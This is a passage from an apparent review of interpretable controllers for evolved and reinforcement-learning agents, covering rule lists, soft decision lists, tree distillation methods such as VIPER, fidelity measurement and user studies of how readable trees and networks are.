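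The final tree can still depend on when learning stopped. In the MountainCar task, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth to get out of a valley. The car loses a point per time step, and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so a score of −200 means the car never got out. In one set of ten runs, two trees did well in training, with scores of −109 and −105, but scored −200 in every test. Custode and Iacca traced the failure to a late change in one leaf's estimates, which made another action look about as good as the right one. When they reversed the change, the trees scored −113 and −108.

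The questions in these trees had stayed the same, but after the change each tree simplified to a single action that the car took in every situation. Someone who had read the trees shortly before the end of training would have described two working strategies, which would have been wrong by the time of the test.

Custode and Iacca also simplify their final trees by running them 100 times and removing every node that the program never visits. This makes the trees shorter, but it can remove a branch that would matter in a rare situation.

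### Ordered rules that do not learn

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) returns to ordinary rule lists, which stay the same throughout an agent's life. Each list ends in a fallback action for situations that no rule covers. Evolution starts from 200 random lists. Each list's score is its average reward minus a penalty for each condition, which is meant to keep lists short. The program also keeps an archive of the best lists of different lengths and with different typical thresholds, so that one successful design does not crowd out all the others.

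BASIL's lists performed well. In MountainCar, the best one scored −88.7, compared with −108.2 for a neural network that the researchers trained for comparison. It consists of five rules and a fallback:

1. If the car is moving right, push right.
2. If its position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and its velocity is above −0.07, push left.
3. If its position is above 0.30, push right.
4. If its position is below 0.60, push left.
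5. If its velocity is above −0.03, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

Every possible position is above 0.30 or below 0.60, so rule 5 and the fallback can never fire. Rule 3 rarely fires, because the car's position cannot exceed 0.60 and its velocity cannot fall below −0.07. The remaining rules amount to pushing right if the car is moving right and left otherwise, so one condition can replace the original seven.

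A similar problem affects their list for Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip up to a certain height. Shahnazari and colleagues interpret each of the three rules as a separate part of the strategy, and say the third stabilises the pendulum near its target. But the third rule leads to the same action as the fallback directly below it, so deleting that rule would not change the controller's behaviour.

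The penalty was supposed to remove conditions like these, but it may have had too little time, since the MountainCar run took only seven generations. The list was still misread, even though it is short, written in plain notation, and fixed during life.

### Rules that fire by degrees

In a soft decision list, every rule fires to some extent. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, use such lists because a learning algorithm can improve the rules by adjusting their numbers in small steps, which is hard to do when a rule either fires or doesn't.

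Each rule, or clause, has a gate, which measures how strongly its condition holds. For percepts *x*, the gate of clause *k* is

*g<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) = σ(*w<sub>k</sub>* · *x* − *τ<sub>k</sub>*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

The gate multiplies each percept by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold *τ<sub>k</sub>*. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probability that clause *k* is responsible for the action is

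*p*(*c<sub>k</sub>* | *x*) = *g<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) × (1 − *g*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)) × … × (1 − *g*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*x*))

This is a soft version of "if no earlier rule has fired". Each clause also has its own probabilities for the possible actions, *π<sub>k</sub>*(*a*), and the list blends them:

*π*(*a* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*(*c<sub>k</sub>* | *x*) *π<sub>k</sub>*(*a*)

In an invented example, clause 1 responds to a carnivore in the south and favours moving north, while clause 2 responds to a plant in the east and favours moving east. Each clause gives its favoured direction a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three directions 0.1.

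A carnivore at the edge of the agent's vision produces a percept of 0.5, and a plant in the next cell produces 1. Let the first gate have a weight of 2 and a threshold of 1.85, and the second a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1.4. Then

- *g*<sub>1</sub> = σ(2 × 0.5 − 1.85) = σ(−0.85) ≈ 0.3
- *g*<sub>2</sub> = σ(1 × 1 − 1.4) = σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.4

Clause 1 is responsible with probability 0.3, and clause 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The probability that neither gate fires is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The published formulas do not assign this remainder to any action, so the action probabilities add up to only 0.58. There is always a remainder because a gate never quite reaches 1.

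A working program has to handle the remainder. The table shows the results of the formulas and of three possible ways to complete them.

| Treatment of the remaining 0.42 | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the formulas | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Scale everything up to add to 1 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Choose a direction at random | 0.343 | 0.331 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
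| Give it to the last clause | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With the first two completions, the agent is slightly more likely to flee than to approach the plant, but with the third it is almost twice as likely to approach as to flee. So we cannot tell from the clauses and their order which action has priority. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo have published their source code, which should show what their program does.

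The priority also shifts with distance. If the carnivore comes right up to the agent, the carnivore percept rises to 1 and the first gate to about 0.54, making a move north more likely under all three completions. In a soft list both conditions always hold to some degree, so every situation is a conflict state, and the reader has to calculate each outcome.

Real clauses are much harder to read than these. Each gate weighs 28 inputs: the closeness of six kinds of cell in each of four directions, the agent's health and energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant 1. The two gates together have two thresholds and 56 weights, as many weights as the neural network that the list replaces. A threshold can't be interpreted alone, because the weight on the constant input has the same effect.

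### How long the populations survived

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo compared soft lists with neural networks in a rebuilt version of a world that Ackley and Littman described in 1991. The world is a 100-by-100 grid with plants, walls, carnivores, and trees that agents can hide in. They ran 4,000 trials for each strategy. A trial ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps. The table shows the average number of steps populations survived, counting those still alive at the end as 2,000.

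| Controller | Evolution and learning | Learning only | Evolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft decision list | 1,277 | 1,149 | 1,013 | not tested |
| Neural network | 1,075 | 1,015 | 837 | 905 |

Populations of agents that walked at random survived 864 steps. With both evolution and learning, 902 of the 4,000 soft-list populations survived to the end, compared with 479 of the neural populations.

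The advantage of about 200 steps is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. Agents with soft lists also used a soft list to judge how well they were doing, so the two groups differed in how they learned as well as in how they chose actions. The experiments also didn't include agents with random soft lists that neither evolved nor learned, which would have shown how well such lists do on their own. And 2,000 steps is a short time for evolution, and neural networks that only evolved did worse than random walkers.

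Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo call soft lists more interpretable "in principle", but they do not test this. They print no evolved clause and leave interpretation to future work. An evolved list also could not show whether agents put breeding before eating, because reproduction in this world is automatic.

### The network that judges situations

Ackley and Littman gave each agent two neural networks. The action network turns percepts into movements. The agent inherits this network's initial weights, and learning changes them during life. The evaluation network turns the same percepts into a single number for how good the situation is. The agent inherits this network's weights too, but they stay fixed for life.

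The evaluation network provides the reward for learning. In the notation of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the reward at time *t* is

*r* = *E*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) − *E*(*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

where *E* is the evaluation. If an agent steps towards a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the reward is positive, and learning makes that step more likely in similar situations. If the evaluation falls, the step becomes less likely. In the 2026 version only the sign of *r* matters, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

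An action network or a rule list can show an agent's priorities, but these describe its behaviour and do not yet establish its goals. The evaluation network is better evidence of goals because it ranks situations regardless of the action that led to them, and because it shapes what the agent learns to do. Suppose two newborn agents have the same action network, but one's evaluation network scores closeness to plants highly and the other's scores closeness to trees highly. They would behave alike at first and should then learn different habits. If we moved the first agent to a world where its old movements no longer brought it near plants, its evaluation network could also help us predict what it would learn next. A fixed rule list can't help in this way because its agent does not learn.

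This argument is limited because the evaluation network scores the present situation and need not represent any future one, so a high score for being near plants is not a plan to reach them. The scores may also have little effect on behaviour. Ackley and Littman reported a "shielding effect" in very long runs, in which there is little selection pressure to correct a bad evaluation network if agents are born with a good action network. Someone who read only such an agent's evaluations might conclude that it seeks out things it actually avoids. A useful test is to replace the evaluation network with a random one and see whether the agent's behaviour changes over its life.

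In NEW TIES the researchers chose the agents' rewards, including a fixed reward for mating that they compared to an orgasm, so these rewards don't show what evolution would have made the agents value. Griffioen and colleagues suggested putting the mating reward into the genome so that evolution could set it. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) addresses the broader problem of agents whose goals nobody can fully specify in advance.

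Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's soft-list agents have an evaluation part that might be readable. Each of its clauses has a gate like those above, but it contributes a single number, *u<sub>k</sub>*, instead of action probabilities:

*E*(*x*) = σ(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*(*c<sub>k</sub>* | *x*) *u<sub>k</sub>* + *b*)

where *b* is a constant. The probability left over when no gate fires causes no trouble here, because it simply adds nothing to the sum. If a clause's gate responded mainly to nearby plants and its *u<sub>k</sub>* was high, we could read it as "being near plants is good". Whether any clause like that evolved is unknown, since Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not print the evaluation clauses either.

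## Trees fitted to evolved neural networks

Most evolved agents have neural networks as controllers, so there are no rules to read. Researchers can produce rules through distillation, which fits a small tree or formula to a network's recorded choices. This creates a second controller that imitates the first but that the agent never uses. Readers need to know how closely the two controllers match, and in which situations, before treating a line of the tree as a fact about the agent.

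### How to distil a network

The basic procedure has three steps.

1. Give the network many sets of percepts and record the action it chooses for each.
2. Set some of these cases aside, and fit a tree or formula to the rest.
3. Run the tree on the cases set aside, and count how often it chooses the same action as the network.

The third step measures fidelity. If *N*(*x*) is the network's action for percepts *x*, *T*(*x*) is the tree's action, and there are *n* held-out cases, then

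fidelity = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> **1**[*T*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = *N*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. The test needs held-out cases because a large tree can simply memorise the ones it learned from.

The usual way to fit a tree is an algorithm from 1984 called CART, short for "classification and regression trees". It considers questions of the form "is this percept above this number?" and chooses the one that best separates the actions. Its usual measure is Gini impurity,

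*G* = 1 − Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *p<sub>a</sub>*<sup>2</sup>

where *p<sub>a</sub>* is the share of cases in which the network chose action *a*. Suppose that a network went left in 50 recorded cases and right in 50, so *G* is 0.5. The question "is the grass reading on the left above 0.5?" splits them into two groups of 50, one with 45 lefts and 5 rights and the other the reverse. Each group has an impurity of 0.18. The question "is energy above 0.5?" gives groups of 30 to 20 and 20 to 30, with an impurity of 0.48. CART therefore asks about grass first. It then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a size limit, and labels each leaf with the most common action there.

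The order of questions in a fitted tree means something different from the order of rules in an evolved list. The top rule in Baptista's lists is the one the program checks first, whereas the top question in a fitted tree is the one that best sorts the recorded cases, and it could change with a different set of cases. We can therefore infer a priority from the tree's action in a conflict state, but not from a question's position in the tree.

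Trees of this kind also have trouble with networks that compare one percept with another, because each question tests a single percept against a fixed number. Suppose a network goes left or right, depending on which side has more grass, and both readings are random numbers between 0 and 1. The best tree with one question matches the network 75 per cent of the time, and a tree with three questions can reach 87.5 per cent. If the tree were given a new percept, "grass on the left minus grass on the right", it could match the network perfectly with one question.

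Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, show how much the choice of percepts can matter. They distilled networks that control simulated drones into decision trees. Fidelity was 78.2 per cent when the trees could use only the 14 raw measurements, and 97.9 per cent when they could use 50 quantities designed by the researchers, such as the distance to the nearest target. The better trees describe the drones' choices in the researchers' terms, but their high fidelity does not show that the networks compute those quantities internally.

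### VIPER and what followed

A tree that learns only from the network's own experience can perform badly when it has to act. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, point out that even a small copying error can change which situations come up next, and the tree then has to act in situations for which it has few examples. A tree that disagrees with the network on 1 per cent of steps has only about a 2 per cent chance of getting through 400 steps without a disagreement.

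*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that deals with this problem. VIPER starts with a tree fitted to the network's choices. It then runs the tree, records the situations the tree reaches, and looks up what the network would have done in each. It adds these cases to the data, fits a new tree, and repeats the process many times. Finally, it keeps the tree that performs best.

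This loop comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER. VIPER's own contribution is to give more weight to situations in which a mistake matters more. The weight of situation *s* is

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the network can expect from there on, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. The weight is therefore the most that a single wrong action could lose.

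Bastani and colleagues use a corridor with two prizes to show why this helps. The bigger prize is down a side exit near the left end, and the slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network walks left and turns down at the exit. A controller that always goes left disagrees with the network at only one place but misses the exit and gets nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward. In the video game Pong, both VIPER and DAGGER produced trees that played perfectly, but VIPER's had 769 nodes and DAGGER's had 7,967.

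The same work shows how a distilled tree can mislead someone who reads it as if it were the network. In a simplified version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in testing. A logic solver then found a fault that the network did not have. From one starting position near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball.

Fitting trees to networks has since become common. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 17 works that do so, more than for any other kind of readable substitute for a network. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees perform below the best possible for their size.

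On harder tasks, the tree often scores lower than the network it was fitted to. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees scored 0.55 on a task with a locked door, compared with 0.97 for the networks, and 164 on a lunar landing task, compared with 283. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids this gap by training a tree directly on the task, but this leaves no network to explain.

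Sometimes the tree does better than the network, as on the landing task in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026). Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes between replacing a network and understanding it. A better tree is good news for someone who wants a replacement, but it should worry someone who wants to understand the network, because it may hide the network's weaknesses. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise warns that a distilled controller's performance alone does not show how well it matches the original.

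High fidelity does not guarantee good performance either. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020) fitted trees to agents in simulated traffic. They report that the largest trees matched the agents in over 99.9 per cent of unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) compared a tree with a logistic regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the percepts, on a lunar landing task. The tree matched the network in 78 per cent of situations, against 73 per cent for the regression, but it earned 46 per cent of the network's reward while the regression earned 198 per cent. Qian and colleagues treat reward as the main measure, but fidelity should come first when reading an evolved agent, because the aim is to learn what the agent does.

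VIPER's weights would be useful for evolved agents too, but agents that evolve without a score have no reward to calculate them from. The closest substitute is the reproductive value that McNamara and colleagues use for animals. One could save the state of the simulated world at a given moment, rerun it many times with each possible first action, and count the agent's surviving offspring. Situations in which the wrong action loses the most offspring would then get the most weight. This would take a lot of computation, but without some weighting like this, a choice that decides whether the agent lives counts no more than a choice between two equally good patches of grass.

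### Distilling 243 evolved agents

Wang and colleagues' grass world, described at the start, is a large test of distillation on evolved agents. Each agent's network has 300 weights and controls only where the agent moves. The researchers ran the world 1,024 times, and 5,613,559 agents lived and died in it.

They distilled only 243 of these, about one in 23,000. To give evolution time to work, they left out every agent that died before time step 105. They also left out agents that lived for fewer than 105 steps, chose the action with the greatest energy gain less than 75 per cent of the time, or took the same action on at least 90 per cent of random percepts.

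For each remaining agent, they drew 1,024 sets of percepts, with each percept chosen uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and recorded the network's action for each set. They compared four methods, using 512 of these cases for fitting and 512 for testing.

| Method | Result | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| CART | Decision tree | At most 5, 10 or 20 splits |
| Genetic search | Formula | Six time limits, from 5 seconds to 45 minutes |
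| Portfolio of genetic searches | Best formula from four searches | Four different random starts |
| Transformer | Formula | One or five candidate formulas kept at each step |

The genetic search evolves formulas much as the world evolves agents, except that it uses a score that rewards fidelity and penalises length. The researchers trained the transformer, the kind of neural network also used in language models, on 450,100 random formulas and the actions each gives for random percepts, so that it learned to infer a formula from actions. The training data included no evolved agents.

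The transformer had higher average fidelity on the test cases than any genetic search, including the 45-minute one, and took only 0.63 or 4.08 seconds per agent, depending on the version. Wang and colleagues plot each method's average fidelity without stating the percentages, and they do not discuss how the trees ranked. They give a numerical fidelity for only one example agent.

The filter limits what we can learn about evolution from these results. If most of the 243 formulas were about finding grass, that would be partly because the researchers had chosen agents that mostly went for the most energy. An agent that often gave up food to keep away from others, for instance, would probably have failed the 75 per cent test. The agents also come from at most 243 of the 1,024 runs, and some may be close relatives.

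Wang and colleagues also let agents use distillation themselves. Every 25 time steps, an agent with plenty of energy distilled its network into a formula and retrained the network on the formula's answers. It then sent a formula to a random agent, which retrained its own network in the same way. In a small preliminary world, where the only formula allowed was "go where there is most grass", agents lived longer. But every agent there sent the same formula whatever its network did, so the benefit came from the researchers' choice of formula rather than from information in the agents' networks. The benefit disappeared in the larger world, which allowed the full range of formulas.

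### A formula that compares grass with age

The example agent comes from a preliminary experiment. It lived for 434 time steps, and the transformer distilled its network into this formula:

action = argmax(grass left, grass up, grass right, age)

"Argmax" gives the position of the largest number in the list. If the first number is the largest, the agent goes left; if the second is, it goes up; if the third is, it goes right; and if the fourth is, it goes down. All four numbers are between 0 and 1, and the grass readings are lower for grass that is further away. Here is what the formula does with the same surroundings at three different ages:

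| Grass left | Grass up | Grass right | Age | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | up |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | up |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | down |

The formula leaves out seven of the eleven percepts, including the agent's energy, the grass below it on the map and the presence of other agents. An agent that follows the formula never stays put.

The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 random percepts, or 99.4 per cent. In the three errors, the network went right while the formula gave left twice and up once. None of the errors involved going down, so the network went down exactly when age was the largest of the four numbers, which is strong evidence that it responds to age.

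It is harder to explain why. An agent moves down the map when all three grass readings are lower than its age *a*. On random percepts, this happens with probability *a*<sup>3</sup>, which is 1 per cent at age 0.2, 13 per cent at 0.5 and 73 per cent at 0.9. An old agent therefore tends to move down whether or not there is grass there.

This change with age could be useful because grass grows back more and more slowly as a run goes on. With the main experiment's settings, the rate halves about every 460 steps. An older agent therefore usually lives in a poorer world than it was born into, and walking steadily in one direction might take it to grass that others have not yet eaten. But age may just be a convenient number that lets the agent choose "down" when the other directions offer little, in which case a constant might work equally well. We could test this by fixing the network's age input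 at a constant such as 0.3 for the agent's whole life. If these agents survived and bred as well as before, the change with age would have no benefit.

When going down conflicts with going towards grass, the direction the agent moves in depends on its age. We can call this a priority in the behavioural sense, as long as we specify that it is a priority between directions of movement. It does not show that the agent puts age before food, since age is an input and not something the agent can pursue.

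### Random percepts and lived percepts

Random percepts vary independently of one another, as in a controlled experiment, so a fitted tree can't use age as a stand-in for something else. It might do so with a recording of an agent's life, where age rises along with everything else that changes over time, such as the scarcity of grass.

However, many random percepts describe situations that the agent never meets, and common situations may be missing. In the main experiment, agents stop breeding when there are 61 of them on a map of 4,624 cells, so an agent must often have few or no others in view. But all four readings for other agents are below 0.1 in only one random set of percepts in 10,000, so a test with 512 sets will probably not include any case where the agent is nearly alone.

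Decisions near starvation can disappear in the same way. With the main experiment's settings, an agent uses about 0.12 units of energy per time step and another 0.10 if it moves. An agent that moves with less than 0.22 units will starve unless it finds food at once. Suppose a network follows the example formula, except that it always stays put when energy is below 0.22 and the grass underfoot is below 0.04, something the formula never does.

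A random set of percepts meets both conditions with probability 0.22 × 0.04, or 0.88 per cent. In real life, the two conditions tend to occur together, because an agent with grass underfoot can eat and is less likely to be starving. Say that the agent makes 400 decisions in its life, 40 of them in this state. The formula's fidelity would then be:

| Cases used for the test | Share of cases near starvation | Fidelity |
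|---|---|---|
| Random percepts | 0.88% | 99.1% |
| All decisions in the agent's life | 10% | 90% |
| Only its decisions near starvation | 100% | 0% |

The formula is wrong whenever the agent is about to starve, yet its fidelity on random percepts is 99 per cent. A test with 512 random cases would include four or five of these situations on average, and three or fewer about a third of the time. The three errors in 512 in the real example are therefore compatible with a hidden rule this rare.

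The real agent probably does not have this particular rule, since all three errors were moves to the right. About 113 of the 512 random percepts should have had energy below 0.22, and the formula was wrong on at most three of them, so the network does not generally behave differently when energy is low. It could still do so in a rare combination of circumstances, and Wang and colleagues do not report the agent's energy in the three cases the formula got wrong.

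Recording the agent's life instead would not fully solve the problem. If only 4 of its 400 decisions were near starvation, a formula could get all of them wrong and still have a fidelity of 99 per cent. Bewley points out that fidelity can be measured on at least three sets of situations: those the network encounters, those the tree encounters when in control, and those that matter for a particular question. For evolved agents, it makes sense to report fidelity on random percepts, on percepts from the agent's life, and separately on situations such as near-starvation, where a single choice can decide whether the agent lives.

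Researchers can also check a claim about the tree on the network itself. Farooq and Iqbal used their trees to calculate safety figures, such as how often drones collide, and then ran the original networks to see whether the figures held. The two sets of figures differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the 97.9 per cent fidelity alone, though only for the properties they checked.

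### Trees with a single leaf

Distillation sometimes produces a tree that is a single leaf, giving the same action in every situation. Qian and colleagues fitted trees to networks that had learned to play video games through rewards, using situations that came up in play. For one network, trained with a method called A2C to play Ms. Pac-Man, the tree always gave action 8, which matched all 173,506 recorded choices. For another A2C network, trained to play Road Runner, the tree was also a single leaf and matched all 278,159 choices.

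A simple tree like this could mean that the network has found a simple strategy, or that it has learned very little and ignores what is on the screen. An A2C network gives each action a probability, and these recordings include only the most likely action, so the probabilities could also change with the screen without ever changing the recorded action. If action 8 always had a probability of about 12 per cent and each of the other eight actions about 11 per cent, the tree would look the same as if action 8 always had a probability of 100 per cent.

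The recordings may also cover too few situations. A player that always takes the same action sees only the situations that action leads to, and the network might react differently elsewhere. Testing the network on random or deliberately varied inputs would help show whether it ever chooses another action. Wang and colleagues removed agents that nearly always took the same action on random percepts, so a single leaf would not describe any of their 243 agents well on such percepts.

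Qian and colleagues rightly treat the perfect match as uninformative. A one-leaf tree always predicts the network's most common action, so its fidelity is the share of cases in which the network takes that action. A larger tree's fidelity should count as evidence that its questions matter only if it exceeds that share.

This matters especially for breeding, which is rare in an agent's life. If an agent's network chooses to breed in 5 out of 1,000 decisions, a tree that never predicts breeding can still have a fidelity of 99.5 per cent. CART might find the breeding rule if it had enough splits, but a small tree will usually use them on more common choices, such as which way to turn. A reader might then conclude from the tree that the agent never breeds, even if it always breeds before it eats when it can do both.

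We can answer this question more directly, without a tree, by giving the network percepts from many conflict states, in which the agent has enough energy to breed and food within reach, and counting how often it chooses each action. If the network has memory, we also have to restore its internal state, since the same percepts could otherwise lead to a different action. Distillation is more useful when we do not yet know what to test. Probably nobody would have thought to test whether Baptista's cave agents compare the light level with the direction of food. A fitted tree could have revealed such a rule, but only if its percepts included that comparison and its recorded cases included caves.

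## How large a controller a person can follow

A fitted tree can usually match its network more closely if it has more questions, but then there is more to read. VIPER's tree for Pong has 769 nodes. Each node is a plain question or an action, yet few people could say what the whole tree does. Even so, researchers often judge whether a policy is interpretable by its form. Saulières, for example, calls a policy "inherently understandable" if its form makes it interpretable, and lists 54 works on such policies. But form doesn't determine size, since a rule list can have four rules or four thousand.

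### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that researchers use the word "interpretable" for several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. His third property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses these definitions and limits tree depth to keep its trees simulatable.

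A person may be able to step through a controller without understanding its parts. Qian and colleagues trace one decision of a tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Anyone can check these three conditions, but the features come from a neural network that compresses the screen, and they have no evident meaning. Baptista's percepts, such as "food is within reach", are much easier to understand.

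A third sense of understanding is being able to predict what the agent will do. Baptista's sixteen-rule list is easy to step through, and nearly all its parts make sense, but his interpretation leaves out the lasting effect of the pheromone flag, which can't be seen in any single pass through the list.

### Rudin's argument and Lipton's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of a black box with a second model to explain it. The second model must sometimes be wrong, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, the user can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10 per cent.

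An explanatory model may closely match the original model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. An explanatory model could reproduce its predictions using race, which correlates with both, and so give the false impression that the original uses race. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can see which inputs it uses without needing a second model to explain it.

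Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, because simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial model that uses more than 130 inputs. This argument applies better to Baptista's worlds, where agents receive ready-made percepts, than to PolyWorld, where they receive raw pixels.

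Lipton objects that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, not even a linear formula, a set of rules or a tree, because any model can be too large for a person to follow. A deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Rudin's and Lipton's positions are closer than they seem. Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability suits every field, and she often favours models with few parts because people can handle only about five to nine things at once. A tree with 769 nodes fails both her test and Lipton's.

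However, her point about faithfulness holds at any size. The agent runs the evolved rule list itself, so a logic solver can be used to answer questions about the agent even if the list is too long for any person to read. If the solver is used on a fitted tree instead, its answers are about the tree and may not hold for the agent.

### How well people follow trees and rules

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. For each model, participants worked out the yes-or-no answer for one input, then judged what it would be if the input changed slightly. The table covers the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Guessing would be right half the time on each question.

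| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs for each answer. In a tree, each question takes three operations and the final leaf takes two, so an answer five questions down takes 17 and one ten questions down takes 32. People became less accurate on trees as the number of operations rose. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models, whose operation counts covered a narrower range.

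The study also shows that "a reasonable time" can vary widely. Some participants spent over 30 minutes on a neural network. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), which compares trees with rule lists and rule sets, instructs participants to skip any question they can't answer in about two minutes.

Slack and colleagues cite six experiments by Lage and others, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex rule sets made people slower but not significantly less accurate. They also cite a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people considered decision trees more understandable than rule-based models. That study measured people's impressions, which can differ from their performance.

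Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) found such a difference in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*. They asked 231 people to predict a simulated car's next actions from four short videos, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was a tree, a program of if-else statements, a text, or a simplified text. With the explanation, people who had the tree got over one more of the four questions right than people who had either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, and those with little computing experience even predicted better with it than with the tree or the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless", although it contained the same logic as the tree.

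Other studies compare readable forms with neural networks. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people worked faster with a tree or an ordered rule list than with a simplified network, and rated both higher. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a similar advantage for trees and paragraphs describing how a car drives. In *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), which had 35 responses, people were more accurate with trees but significantly faster in only one of two comparisons.

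Together, these studies are good evidence that people follow small trees better than small networks. They don't establish a maximum size, and in most of their tasks people work out what a model does in one given case. Someone reading an evolved controller usually wants to know which cases lead to a given action, such as breeding. Lipton distinguishes the length of one path from the size of the whole model. In a balanced tree with 32 leaves, five questions are enough to find the action for one case, but finding every case in which the agent breeds can mean checking all 32 leaves.

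### Measuring readability without people

User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured readability without human subjects. They fitted about 40,000 small controllers to trained neural networks. These controllers were linear formulas, smaller networks and trees, including "oblique" trees, whose tests combine several percepts. The researchers then "unfolded" each controller into a Python program that spells out every operation, since a single command such as "predict" could hide any amount of computation.

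They measured how long each program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. The time represents the effort of working through one decision, and the size represents the effort of reading the whole controller. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by time, but when judged by size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters, as Lipton had suggested.

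Making a controller more readable did not always reduce its reward. In a lunar landing task, readability could increase up to a point with no loss of reward, and a small network offered the best compromise between the two. In Pong the best compromise was a tree, and only controllers above a certain level of readability solved the game. But in Seaquest, where the controller receives 180 numbers, none of the small controllers reached the target score. The number of inputs was the best predictor of readability on both measures, so the controllers of simulated animals like Baptista's ants, which have only six percepts, may be easier to read.

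These measurements are imperfect substitutes for human effort. One of the unfolded programs multiplies a car's velocity by 30.830, which is easy for a computer but not for most people. Renaming the variable "s[1]" to "velocity" would make the program larger in bytes but easier to read. Kohler and colleagues did not test their measures on people, but they show that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies.

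Neither measurement shows whether a single question in a tree makes sense. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, calculates the effective number of inputs in a question as

*N* = 1 / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *ρ<sub>j</sub>*<sup>2</sup>

where *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is input *j*'s share of the total weight, ignoring signs. If one input has all the weight, *N* is 1. If 28 inputs have equal weight, as they could in a gate of the soft decision lists described earlier, *N* is 28.

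Yang made the questions in trees simpler by training the trees to concentrate their weight on few inputs. On a wine data set, this reduced the average *N* from 8.94 to 1.54, and accuracy fell from 100 to 93.9 per cent. On images of digits, the average *N* fell from 45.28 to 9.06, but accuracy rose from 92.3 to 94.6 per cent.

### Cutting large trees down

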